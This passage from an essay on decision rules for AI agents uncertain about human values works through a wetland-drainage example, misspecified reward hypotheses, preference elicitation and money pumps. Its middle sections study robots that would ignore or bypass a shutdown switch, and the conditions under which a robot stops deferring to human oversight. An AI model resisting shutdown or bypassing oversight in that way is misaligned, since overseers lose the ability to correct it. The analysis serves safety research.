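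Philosophers disagree about whether recklessness is a mistake. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a devil who repeatedly offers to multiply a dying person's remaining years by ten in return for a 0.1 per cent cut in the chance of getting them. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 trades the chance is below one in $10^{21}$. To stop at any point, though, the person must refuse an enormous gain because of a tiny extra risk, which also seems wrong. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless conclusion and distrusts the intuition against it, because people are poor at telling small probabilities apart. Jurors, for instance, convict just as readily on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, rejects the reckless conclusion, and Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities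 and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes between the extremes.

Bounds seem easier to defend for an AI learning what people want than for a moral philosopher. If residents cared a hundred million times as much about the wetland as others care about farmland, they would make huge sacrifices for it, and other people would see them doing so. This argument covers only outcomes people have had a chance to make sacrifices over.

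### Listing the same candidate twice

Suppose the designer has no idea how likely F and W are and weights them equally. The expected values are 2 for full drainage, 2.5 for partial drainage and 0 for leaving, so the agent chooses partial drainage. Now suppose the list contains F twice, as "people want farmland" and "people want land they can farm", with identical values. With equal weights, the two versions of F have a total weight of 2/3. The expected values become 4.67, 3.67 and 0, so the agent chooses full drainage, although the designer has learned nothing new about what people want.

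Listing the same value function twice doesn't change the choice under maximin or minimax regret, because the duplicate can't alter any action's lowest value or largest regret. This is an advantage if a language model or a committee writes the list, since either may phrase one idea in several ways.

The equal weights cause this problem. A designer who gave F a weight of 0.5 after reflection would split that weight between the two versions, and the decision would not change. But the designer would have to recognise the duplicates, and near-duplicates are harder to spot. If two value functions agree about every option except one the agent will never face, it isn't obvious whether to count them once or twice.

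### When the right value function is missing

Maximin and minimax regret offer guarantees that cover only the value functions on the list. Suppose people want flood safety, but nobody listed it. Under the original two candidates, minimax regret chose partial drainage and guaranteed a regret of at most 4, but the actual regret is 10. Maximin left the wetland alone, for a regret of 50. The expected-value agent happened to choose the best option, but a different omission could reverse the order.

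Research on learning from people usually assumes that the true value function is in the hypothesis set. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) explicitly requires the unknown reward function to belong to a known class with values between 0 and 1. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) begins a proof by assuming that a true reward parameter exists. When the assumption fails, the hypothesis set is *misspecified*.

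More experience doesn't necessarily help. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the class of functions a learner can represent excludes the correct one, extra data can't remove the resulting error. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) puts a figure on the cost. Its bound on the learner's total shortfall gains the term

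$$\eta H^3 T \zeta^2$$

where $T$ is the number of episodes, $H$ their length, $\zeta$ the size of the misspecification and $\eta$ a setting of the training method. Because the term grows in proportion to $T$, the bound no longer implies that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

A misspecified learner may also misinterpret what people do. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it further away from her, but none of the robot's candidate objectives involves distance from people. A standard learner treats her push as evidence for one of its existing candidates and changes its objective in a way she didn't intend. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) finds the same weakness in methods that keep a full probability distribution over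 hypotheses, including Inverse Reward Design. These methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In the valley, the AI would mistake a resident who opposes drainage because her house stands on shrinking peat for a supporter of W, and might respond by promising to dig after the herons have nested.

If none of the robot's candidate objectives explains a person's behavior well, the set may be missing the right one. The woman's push, for example, is an inefficient way to achieve any of the candidates. The 2018 paper's method has the robot learn less from such corrections, which reduced unintended learning in a user study with a robot arm. But a flexible enough model may fit whatever people do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that its standard model can explain any policy that gives every action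 a nonzero probability. Its method therefore returns a well-defined reward even if people choose actions very differently from how the model assumes, and that reward may not be theirs.

Asking people to write more candidates has a limit too. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) considers people who are mistaken about what a robot can do. They write a reward that would produce the behaviour they expect if the robot worked as they imagine. The paper proves that in some cases every such reward leads the actual robot to violate their expectations.

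### An off switch and a sign error

Misspecification also weakens an argument for building uncertain agents in the first place. Earlier theorems on assistance games showed that a robot unsure of human values has a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command tells it something about which actions are good. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how this can fail. ("Incorrigibility" means resistance to correction or shutdown, and CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a form of assistance game.)

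In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot treat the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. This loses 50 points in 5 per cent of all cases, or 2.5 on average. The human can never gain more than 2, so the expected value of the arrangement is negative.

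Adding an off switch doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. Replacing expected value with maximin or minimax regret wouldn't help either, because the risky action is better than both alternatives under each of the robot's candidate value functions.

Forcing the robot to obey the switch raises the expected value to 0.9. But if the robot can bypass the switch, the faulty version will. Carey says that a wrong prior could cause the same problems, and that the earlier theorems don't apply because they assume the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey also considers a safeguard in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and defers permanently if it predicted those orders badly. This safeguard fails if the robot's model of the world treats two different actions as one, because its predictions will then look perfect.

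Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from the main objective. It proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind, and instead uses several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety first. Both approaches make safety depend less on listing the right candidates, but somebody still has to specify the module or the safety rewards correctly.

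### Never ruling a candidate out

Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise the probability of a candidate value function once it is zero. A designer might therefore keep every candidate's probability at or above a minimum, such as 0.01, so that the agent can recover if it dismisses a candidate too early.

The objection is that the agent never stops acting on mistaken value functions. Suppose it manages many wetlands, and for each one picks a candidate at random, weighted by probability, and does what is best under it. If F is right and W's probability stays at 0.01, the agent wrongly leaves about one wetland in a hundred alone. It loses 10 points each time, or about 100 points per thousand wetlands.

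An expected-value agent does better in this example, since a probability of 0.01 is too small to change its choice. But a minimum probability makes fanaticism permanent. If a candidate with a probability of 0.01 rates any drainage below about −673, the agent never drains the wetland, however much evidence accumulates against that candidate. Under maximin and minimax regret, the exact minimum probability doesn't matter.

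A designer could avoid these drawbacks by using the minimum only to judge how bad a mistake would be and letting the agent choose by its ordinary probabilities. Neither version helps with a value function that nobody has thought of.

### How people choose the set

The simplest way to define the set is with bounds. A user may say that each reward lies between two numbers, as in Regan and Boutilier's work, or a designer may include every reward with a given correlation to a proxy. But under the worst-case rules, the most extreme values the bounds allow tend to determine the choice.

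Another method keeps only the candidates that fit the data well enough, either by taking a confidence region or by dropping those less plausible than some threshold. Evidence can then shrink the set, but it can't remove a candidate that explains the data as well as the leading one and differs from it only in situations nobody has yet observed.

Many programs draw a random sample from a probability distribution and apply a worst-case rule to the sample. A candidate value function with a probability of 0.01 appears in a sample of 100 about 63 per cent of the time, and one with a probability of 0.001 about 10 per cent. If flood safety has a probability of 0.01 and the other 99 per cent is divided between F and W, an agent applying minimax regret to such a sample will drain the wetland fully in about 63 per cent of runs and partly in nearly all the others. Although the rule itself ignores probabilities,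 its choice then depends on them, and partly on chance in the draw.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Sometimes two sources of evidence give confident but conflicting answers. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Bayes' rule would multiply the probabilities of the two observations under each candidate. Suppose a toast-lover would say "toast" with probability 0.99 and eat this much cake with probability 0.001, with the numbers reversed for a cake-lover. A strange third candidate that gives the observations probabilities of 0.03 and 0.04 then comes out ahead, by 0.0012 to 0.00099, although it explains neither of them well. (These numbers are invented.)

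At least one source must be wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a wider distribution over rewards. They set four requirements for it:

1. It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source has some weights wrong.
2. It should include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, some of the rewards should favour flights in between.
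3. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the rewards should lead to it too.
4. The behaviours that follow from the two sources should be about equally common.

The fourth requirement bears on duplicates, because it balances what the agent would do and not how many reward functions are on the list.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) simulates an agent that follows one source's reward some of the time and the other's the rest of the time. It then infers a single reward that would explain the mixed behaviour, and repeats this with different proportions. Every reward in the resulting distribution produces a blend of the two original behaviours. Following any of these rewards is therefore no worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two sources, though this is a weak guarantee if both sources are badly wrong.

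MIRD meets the third and fourth requirements but generally not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, also mixes in behaviour from rewards that combine weights from both sources. This covers more possible errors but leaves the agent less sure what to do.

The conflict appears in a simulated kitchen where one source gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Cake and toast need dough, while pasta needs plain flour. If both sources are right that pasta isn't the best choice, the robot should make dough. If one is wrong about cake and the other about toast, pasta might be best and the robot should keep the flour. The robot made dough with MIRD and kept the flour with MIRD-IF. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider each choice correct under a different requirement, so a designer has to decide how far to trust the sources before choosing a method.

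### Does choosing the set bring a prior back in?

A designer can specify a set of value functions more easily than a prior over them. It is easier to say that some residents may care about flooding than to say whether the probability that they do is 0.01 or 0.03, and Dominitz and Manski's objection to invented probabilities still applies.

But evidence alone can't determine which value functions belong in the set. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a world of grass and dirt. Since that world has no lava, her reward function can't rule out a candidate that values lava at a billion. A designer who leaves that candidate out does so because it seems absurd, which is a judgement of probability that only sorts candidates into included and excluded.

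Whether a value function is in the set or left out can matter more than its precise probability. Suppose the designer keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 0.05. If the probability of the flood-safety value function rises from 0.049 to 0.051, an agent that picks the single option with the lowest maximum regret drains the wetland fully instead of partly, even though the options' expected values hardly change.

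The set also determines the least favourable prior for regret, whose weights nobody chose. With only F and W in the set, this prior gives F a probability of 5/9. Adding flood safety changes the probabilities to 2/3 for W, 1/3 for flood safety and 0 for F. An agent that minimises maximum regret by randomising then chooses a lottery that would be optimal for someone certain that F is wrong, even though the designer thought F four times as likely as W.

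So choosing the set brings back part of a prior, and it seems better to state that part openly. A designer could use a set of priors, with F's share of the probability between 0.4 and 0.8 as before and flood safety limited to at most 0.02 of the total. The worst expected values are then about 0.39 for full drainage, 1.56 for partial drainage and −1 for leaving. The agent chooses partial drainage, as it would without the flood-safety candidate, and would switch only if the designer raised the limit to about 0.12.

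## Will the agent ask questions and learn what people want?

In most of the calculations so far, the wetland AI acts on what it already knows. Suppose it can first ask the residents a question whose answer shows for certain whether F or W is right, but asking subtracts $c$ points under either candidate. The AI then drains the wetland fully if F is right and leaves it alone if W is right, so asking is worth $10-c$ under F and $-c$ under W.

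| Rule | Best result without asking | Result of asking | Asks if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 6.8 | $8-c$ | $c<1.2$ |
| Minimax regret, one option outright | Largest regret of 4 | Largest regret of $c$ | $c<4$ |
| Minimax regret, randomised | Largest regret of 8/3 | Largest regret of $c$ | $c<8/3$ |
| Maximin, status quo at 0 | 0 | $-c$ | Never |

If a minimax-regret agent pays to learn the answer, the fee is its only regret, because it compares itself with someone who already knew the answer and paid nothing. For an expected-value agent, the answer is worth the smallest expected regret it could achieve without asking. That amount is 1.2 when the probability of F is 0.8, and it peaks at 8/3 when the probability is 5/9, the least favourable prior. So no expected-value agent would pay more than a minimax-regret agent that can randomise would. A minimax-regret agent that must pick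 one option outright would pay up to 4, which is more than an expected-value agent would pay under any prior.

An expected-value agent with a prior of 0.99 on F expects to gain only 0.06 points from the answer. Asking would lose it 0.1 points, so it doesn't ask. If its confidence in F is misplaced, it destroys the herons' habitat.

A maximin agent won't give up any points to ask, because if W is right, it would lose them only to confirm that it should do nothing. But this depends on where W's zero point is set. With 7 added to every W value, partial drainage guarantees 6 and asking guarantees $7-c$, so the agent will give up as much as 1 point to ask. With 10 added, both candidates' best options are worth 10, maximin coincides with minimax regret, and an agent that chooses without randomizing will give up as much as 4. With 20 added, the agent again won't give up anything, because full drainage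 guarantees 10 and no answer can improve on that under F.

### The off switch as a question

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and other researchers proposed, treats human oversight as a question of this kind. A robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, do nothing, or defer to a human. If it defers, the human either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. A human who knows what she wants, and acts on it, will choose the better of the two outcomes whichever candidate is right. Write $x$ for the plan and $o$ for doing nothing. Then

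$$\sum_i p_i \max\{V_i(x), V_i(o)\} \;\ge\; \max\Big\{\sum_i p_i V_i(x),\ \sum_i p_i V_i(o)\Big\}$$

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can expect if it decides for itself. If the plan is to drain the wetland fully, the left side is 8 and the right side is 6.8. The difference is again 1.2, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether F or W is right. An expected-value agent therefore has a reason of its own to let her control the switch.

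That reason weakens if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ under either candidate. For a robot with a prior of 0.8 on F, deferring is then worth $8-9.2e$, so it stops deferring once she errs more than about 13 per cent of the time. With a prior of 0.99, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent, and a robot certain of F never defers to anyone who might err. A minimax-regret agent choosing outright tolerates more mistakes, because the largest regret from deferring is $10e$, which stays below that of partial drainage until she errs 40 per cent of the time. A maximin agent with the status quo at 0 gains nothing by deferring, but it also doesn't try to drain the wetland.

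The original result left open where the robot's uncertainty comes from. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human first sends the robot comparisons between options, some of them mistaken, and the robot uses them to infer a probability distribution over her value function. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only the best-fitting value function never deferred, whereas robots that kept a distribution, even an approximate one, sometimes did. In practice, a system that produces a point estimate of people's values, as a standard reward model does, lacks this incentive to accept supervision.

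If every message burdens the human, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who wants to keep her supervisory role shouldn't penalise the robot for asking.

The problem with incomparable options that Benavoli and colleagues describe also applies here. If an interface forces the human to choose between two such options, the robot treats her inconsistent choices as errors. If it is also certain what she values, it will prefer to act without her.

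Their remedy is to let her say that the options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several value functions for her instead of one. No other action then dominates deferring to a rational human, though this doesn't prove that deferring is best. When her value functions conflict, the robot can't rank its own actions either. In the model it then takes no action, much as Bewley's agent keeps to the status quo.

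The argument for deferring can also fail if the true value function is missing from the robot's set, which is why Carey's robot with the sign error ignored the human. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the human and the robot disagree about facts. A resident who wants farmland but wrongly believes that drained peat is barren would stop the drainage, and a robot with better soil data would foresee her mistake. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose that the robot give strict priority to obeying an explicit shutdown command, however certain it is, so that no gain on the task can outweigh obedience.

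### Choosing what to ask

One answer rarely removes all of an agent's uncertainty, so the agent also has to choose which question to ask next. Regan and Boutilier tested ways of choosing in 2009 on 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states, five actions and 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered questions like "Is this reward at least $b$?", where $b$ was halfway between the reward's current bounds, so each answer halved the range for that reward.

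They tried two ways of choosing the next question. The simpler one was to ask about the reward with the widest range. The other was to multiply each range by how often the agent's current policy would collect that reward, which avoids questions that could hardly affect the decision. With minimax regret, this second method also counted how often the adversary's policy would collect the reward. They combined each method with policies chosen by minimax regret and by maximin, for four procedures in total.

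Minimax regret with the weighted questions did best. It reduced the largest possible regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was close to optimal after 50 questions, and the rest mostly served to prove this. Except at the very start, this procedure also guaranteed a higher worst-case value than the procedures designed to maximise it, because its questions were more informative.

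By the end, the total width of the ranges was still 67.8 per cent of its original value. Asking about the widest range each time reduced the total width to 15.6 per cent, but regret fell more slowly. An agent that knows full drainage is best doesn't need to know whether partial drainage is worth 5 or 6.

The difference was larger when the task was to allocate computing resources to two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. With the weighted questions, the agent asked about 12 per cent of the combinations on average under minimax regret and 68 per cent under maximin. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions.

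These experiments support minimax regret as a guide to which questions matter. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent would choose to ask, because the experimenters made all four procedures ask questions and did not penalize asking. The simulated users also never gave a wrong answer.

A different reservation is that the cost $c$ isn't negligible when the agent questions real people. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 volunteers from academic communities to compare possible results of the US heart transplant system. Each result had six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travelled. The volunteers answered about 40 questions each (range 17 to 74), and the weights inferred from their answers predicted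 about 76 per cent of their responses to ten further questions. People who gave up did so after eight questions on average.

The researchers averaged the volunteers' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise value as measured by those averages. In a simulation based on records from 2019, the policy achieved 95 per cent of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the existing policy. However, always choosing the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require precise weights, at least as judged by these volunteers' averaged values.

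Zilberstein and colleagues decided against questions driven by minimax regret because a regret bound for one set of options generally doesn't hold for another. They wanted weights that would remain useful as transplant rules and the supply of hearts changed. Focusing on the current options saved Regan and Boutilier many questions, but it is a drawback when the options change. If the wetland AI has learned only that full drainage beats the other two options, and an engineer then proposes raised fields between the reed beds, the AI has to start asking again.

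Minimax regret can provide a lasting guarantee if the agent considers every conceivable mix of results instead of only the feasible ones. Zilberstein and colleagues represent both a mix of results and a person's weights as lists of non-negative numbers with length 1. The best mix for someone with weights $u$ is then $u$ itself, so the largest regret from acting on an estimate $\hat u$ is

$$\max_u \,(1-\hat u\cdot u) = \tfrac12 \max_u \lVert \hat u-u\rVert^2$$

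where $u$ ranges over all the weights that still fit the answers. To know the weights to within 0.05, the agent has to reduce this regret to 0.00125. In simulations with six measures, their own algorithm reached its accuracy targets with fewer questions than the minimax-regret method.

### Plans the agent abandons

An answer that might be wrong doesn't eliminate a candidate, which is a problem for both maximin and minimax regret. Taylor, who proposed the low-impact maximin agent, uses an example with two candidates, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and three outcomes to show how such an agent could learn.

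| Outcome | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 5 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 5 |
| $x_3$, a compromise | 3 | 3 |

Before choosing, the agent sees a signal that points to the right candidate 75 per cent of the time. If it ignores the signal, a maximin agent chooses the compromise, which guarantees 3. If it follows the signal, choosing $x_1$ or $x_2$ accordingly, its expected value is $0.75\times5=3.75$ under either candidate. A maximin agent that compares whole policies therefore plans to follow the signal, and it doesn't need a prior to do so.

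Suppose the signal points to $v_1$ and the agent then applies maximin again. Both candidates are still possible, because the signal could be wrong. Outcome $x_1$ has a worst value of 0 and the compromise has a worst value of 3, so the agent takes the compromise. It would do the same after the other signal. It therefore ends up with 3 in every case, even though it had a plan worth 3.75 that already accounted for both signals.

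This is *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent makes the best plan by its own rule and later, by the same rule, departs from it. (A money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off, can exploit such reversals.) It arises because the agent takes the minimum at a different point in the calculation. If $a_s$ is the action it plans to take after signal $s$, the value of the plan is

$$\min_i \sum_s P(s\mid i)\,V_i(a_s)$$

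In the plan, a low value after one signal can be offset by a high value after the other. Once the signal has arrived, the agent considers only $\min_i V_i(a_s)$, so the value after the other signal no longer counts. Expected value avoids this problem because it sums values over both candidates and signals, so the best plan consists of the best action after each signal. With even odds on $v_1$ and $v_2$, an expected-value agent gives $v_1$ a probability of 0.75 after the first signal and chooses $x_1$, as planned.

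A minimax-regret agent can abandon its plan too. Suppose the residents' answer about the wetland is right 75 per cent of the time. If the agent has to pick options outright, its best plan is to drain fully if they say F and partly if they say W. The largest regret is then 2.25, instead of 4 without the answer, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 1.75 points to hear it. But if it minimises regret again after hearing the answer, it drains partly whatever they say. It has then given up points for nothing, and an agent that foresaw this wouldn't ask.

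An expected-value agent with a prior of 0.8 on F wouldn't give up anything for this answer either, but for a consistent reason. Even if the residents say W, the probability of F falls only to 4/7, which is just high enough for full drainage to remain the best choice.

A designer could make the agent commit to its original plan, but for Taylor's low-impact agent this would give up the protection that maximin was meant to provide in the actual world. The guarantee of 3.75 is only an average over signals. If $v_2$ is right and the signal misleads the agent, the outcome is worth 0. Taylor saw no clear way to let the agent learn without relaxing the safety guarantee.

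### Weighting the candidates by the evidence

Another repair is to let evidence reduce a candidate's influence without eliminating it. Halpern and Leung (2013) explain why this is needed in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, using the example of a delivery robot that has fallen down stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke either one cupcake or ten, depending on the height of the stairs. Continuing the delivery is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0. Counting the broken cupcakes before deciding lowers the value of the outcome by 4,999. Under minimax regret, the robot counts, because its largest regret is then 4,999 instead of 10,000.

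A passer-by now reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, which should make ten breakages seem less likely. But if the robot updates each hypothesis separately, it concludes only that the broken cupcakes, whether one or ten, are all among the other 900. Both hypotheses remain in the set as before, so the robot still counts. It would do so even if the passer-by had reported that the first 990 were intact.

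Halpern and Leung give each hypothesis a weight that depends on how well it predicted the evidence $E$. If all hypotheses start with a weight of 1, the new weights are

$$\alpha_i=\frac{P(E\mid i)}{\max_j P(E\mid j)}$$

The agent multiplies each regret by the weight of its hypothesis and then minimises the largest result. After the passer-by's report, the ten-breakage hypothesis has a weight of about 0.39. The weighted regret of continuing is therefore about 3,900, which is less than 4,999, so the robot continues without counting. (This calculation and the two that follow are original.)

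The method also works in Taylor's example. After a signal for $v_1$, the weights are 1 for $v_1$ and 1/3 for $v_2$. The largest weighted regret is 5/3 for outcome $x_1$ and 2 for the compromise, so an agent choosing outright follows the signal and chooses $x_1$.

It doesn't always prevent the agent from abandoning its plan. Suppose the residents' answer about the wetland is right only 55 per cent of the time. The best outright plan is still to drain fully if they answer F and partly if they answer W, with a largest regret of 3.25. But after they answer F, the weight on W is 0.82. Full drainage then has a weighted regret of 4.9 and partial drainage has one of 4, so the agent drains partly instead.

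However, the weights let the agent learn over time. If the observations come from a stable source, the weight of the hypothesis closest to the truth almost surely tends to 1 and the other weights tend to 0. The agent's choices then approach those of an expected-value agent. Halpern and Leung compare this with an earlier proposal to drop every hypothesis whose relative likelihood falls below a threshold. The agent also learns under that proposal, but somebody has to pick the threshold. In Taylor's example, a threshold of 0.5 would eliminate $v_2$ after one signal, but a threshold of 0.3 would keep it.

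Halpern and Leung stress that their method is appropriate only if the source is stable. A thousand answers from one resident with settled views meet that condition, but answers from people who disagree, or from someone whose values change as the valley does, may not. The weights don't change if the candidates predict the same answers, as can happen when attention and default choices are unknown. The agent then keeps minimising ordinary regret, which seems reasonable, since it has learned nothing that distinguishes the candidates.

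### Kosoy's objection to learning with regret

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, doubts that regret is a good basis for learning. Kosoy regards *adversarial bandits* as the closest that minimax expected regret comes to providing one. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. In the adversarial version, an opponent sets the payoffs, and the learner tries to do almost as well as if it had always chosen the option that was best in hindsight.

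Kosoy argues that this kind of learning doesn't extend to Markov decision processes, where actions also change the situation, because it would require an infeasible amount of data. Even for bandits, Kosoy sees a hidden assumption that the opponent doesn't react to what the learner does. The comparison with hindsight needs this assumption because past payoffs don't show what another choice would have earned if the opponent would have reacted to it. But people react to an AI's actions. If the AI had left every wetland alone for ten years, the residents might have moved away or learned to like herons, and then their answers would have been different.

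The objection seems strongest for an AI that has to learn by acting. Regan and Boutilier's agent could ask about any reward without first reaching the situation where it would receive that reward, so it never had to choose between gathering information and doing well. An opponent limited to a fixed list of candidate value functions is also much weaker than one that can change the payoffs every round. Halpern and Leung's convergence result also partly answers the objection, but their example of a stable source is a series of coin tosses, which the observer's actions don't affect.

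Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, uses a weighted form of maximin. It avoids dynamic inconsistency by having the agent keep account of what its plan would have earned after observations that didn't occur. In Taylor's example, suppose the signal points to $v_1$. The agent had planned to choose $x_2$ after the other signal, which contributes $0.75\times5=3.75$ under $v_2$ and nothing under $v_1$. It adds these amounts to the values of its remaining choices:

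| Choice after the signal for $v_1$ | Total under $v_1$ | Total under $v_2$ | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The agent now chooses $x_1$ and keeps to its plan, but only by crediting $v_2$ with value from events that never happened. This is the kind of trade between possible worlds that Taylor wanted to rule out. Crediting value this way also doesn't make a maximin agent willing to give up more for information. With the status quo at 0, the wetland AI would still refuse to give up a hundredth of a point for a perfect answer.

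## Can another party exploit the agent?

Other people can profit from an agent that abandons a plan halfway through or ranks two options differently when a third is available. They can offer it a series of trades or add options to its list. They can also misreport what they want or choose which evidence the agent sees. None of the three rules protects the agent against all four methods.

### Trades that go in a circle

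Suppose an agent has three candidate value functions and holds one of three options.

| Option | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If only a and b are available, the largest regret is 1 for a and 2 for b, so a minimax-regret agent picks a. By the same reasoning, it picks b over c, and c over a. If the agent holds a, another party can therefore offer to swap it for c, then c for b, then b for a, charging 0.4 points each time. With a fee of $f$, the largest regret is $1+f$ for swapping and $2-f$ for refusing, so the agent accepts any fee below 0.5. After three swaps, it holds a again and has lost 1.2 points under every candidate.

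Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give a similar cycle, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) finds that cycles can arise in a wider class of preferences that compare outcomes with what might have been. Minimax regret can produce a cycle because its benchmark changes with each pair of options. Expected value and maximin give every option a number that doesn't depend on the alternatives, so they can't produce a cycle.

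Randomising slows the losses but doesn't stop them. An agent that can randomise accepts each swap with probability $(2-f)/3$, where $f$ is the fee in points. Someone who charges 1 point and keeps repeating the offers collects an average of a third of a point per offer.

The obvious defence is to look ahead, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). An agent that knows all three offers are coming foresees that it would accept the last one and end up back at a, having paid three fees. It would rather keep c, so it makes the first swap, paying one fee for something it prefers to what it had, and then stops.

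But the other party can ask for the money first. The agent holds a and can pay 0.4 to end the trading. If it refuses, it can swap a for b at no charge, and if it refuses that too, it can swap a for c at no charge. At the last step it would take c. At the second step it would therefore take b, because it prefers b to c. So its first choice is between b and paying 0.4 to keep a, and it pays. It could have kept a without paying by refusing every offer.

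Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) argue that standard backward reasoning relies on an assumption that is hard to defend, namely that an agent would still trust its own rationality after acting irrationally. An argument in which the agent pays at the first step and the dealing ends there doesn't need that assumption. Gustafsson also describes a longer version that extracts over a million dollars if adding the same sum to both options doesn't change the agent's preference between them. Minimax regret meets this condition.

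### Selling a plan and then a way out of it

A maximin agent is vulnerable in a different way, because it may abandon its plan after learning something. In Taylor's example, the agent plans to follow a signal, which is worth 3.75 on average under either candidate, but after seeing the signal it prefers the compromise worth 3.

Before the signal arrives, an agent that holds the compromise will therefore pay 0.7 for a contract that delivers whichever outcome the signal favours. Once the signal arrives, that outcome might be worth 0, and the agent will pay another 2.9 to get the compromise back. It then holds the compromise again but has lost 3.6 points, whatever the signal was and whichever candidate is right.

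An agent that looks ahead won't buy the contract. If it already has the contract, it will give up as much as 3 points to prevent the later offer, since 0.75 is better than the 0.1 it otherwise expects to be left with.

Gustafsson builds a pump of this second kind for a pattern of choices that Ellsberg made famous. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A maximin agent would rather bet on red than on black, because there might be no black balls. It would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which wins two-thirds of the time, than on "red or yellow", which might win only a third of the time.

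Suppose the agent gets the bet on "red or yellow" if a fair coin lands heads, and the bet on black if it lands tails. After the toss, the agent would pay to swap either bet for the one it prefers. But its overall chance of winning is exactly one half with or without the swaps, so the fees don't improve its odds. An agent that foresees this will pay a smaller fee before the toss to avoid being offered the swaps.

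An agent that maximizes expected value avoids all of these money pumps. The usual counterexample is an endless series of offers, each adding a little money, but anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a penalty. Each offer looks worth taking. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require an agent that looks ahead to accept them all, because if it foresaw accepting them all, it would refuse the first.

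### Can the agent just stick to its plan?

*On The Independence Axiom*, a post on decision theory, defends *resolute choice*, in which an agent picks the best plan for the whole sequence of choices and carries it out without reconsidering. This would stop the pumps above. Going round the circle is worse under every candidate than keeping *a*, so no agent that applies minimax regret to whole plans would choose it. A resolute maximin agent would likewise refuse to pay to get out of Taylor's contract.

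*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, arguing that rational action is a local matter. Gustafsson goes further and rejects six versions of resoluteness. If the agent sticks to its plan while preferring to depart from it, it acts against its own preferences. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, that suggests the original ones were flawed. If adopting a plan makes it unable to depart, it has gained an option that the original problem didn't contain, and the other party can make that option expensive.

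These seem to be good objections to resoluteness as a theory of rationality, but they matter less to an engineer, who can compute a policy in advance and install it instead of the rule, without caring whether this justifies the rule. The practical drawbacks are that the agent will also carry out a plan based on a mistake, and that a maximin agent loses its worst-case guarantee once the signal has arrived.

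A simpler repair for minimax regret is for the agent to record the best value available under each candidate at the start, here 3, and measure all later regrets from those figures. Options a, b and c then tie at 2, and any fee makes a swap worse than refusing. This amounts to maximin with fixed zero points, so cycles can't occur. But the agent's choices would then depend on options it can no longer have, which Gustafsson regards as caring about sunk costs. The repair also gives other people a reason to influence the original list of options.

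### Adding an option nobody wants

Suppose an opponent of drainage submits a fourth proposal for the wetland, which is to flood the neighbouring farmland as well. This proposal is terrible under F and very good under W.

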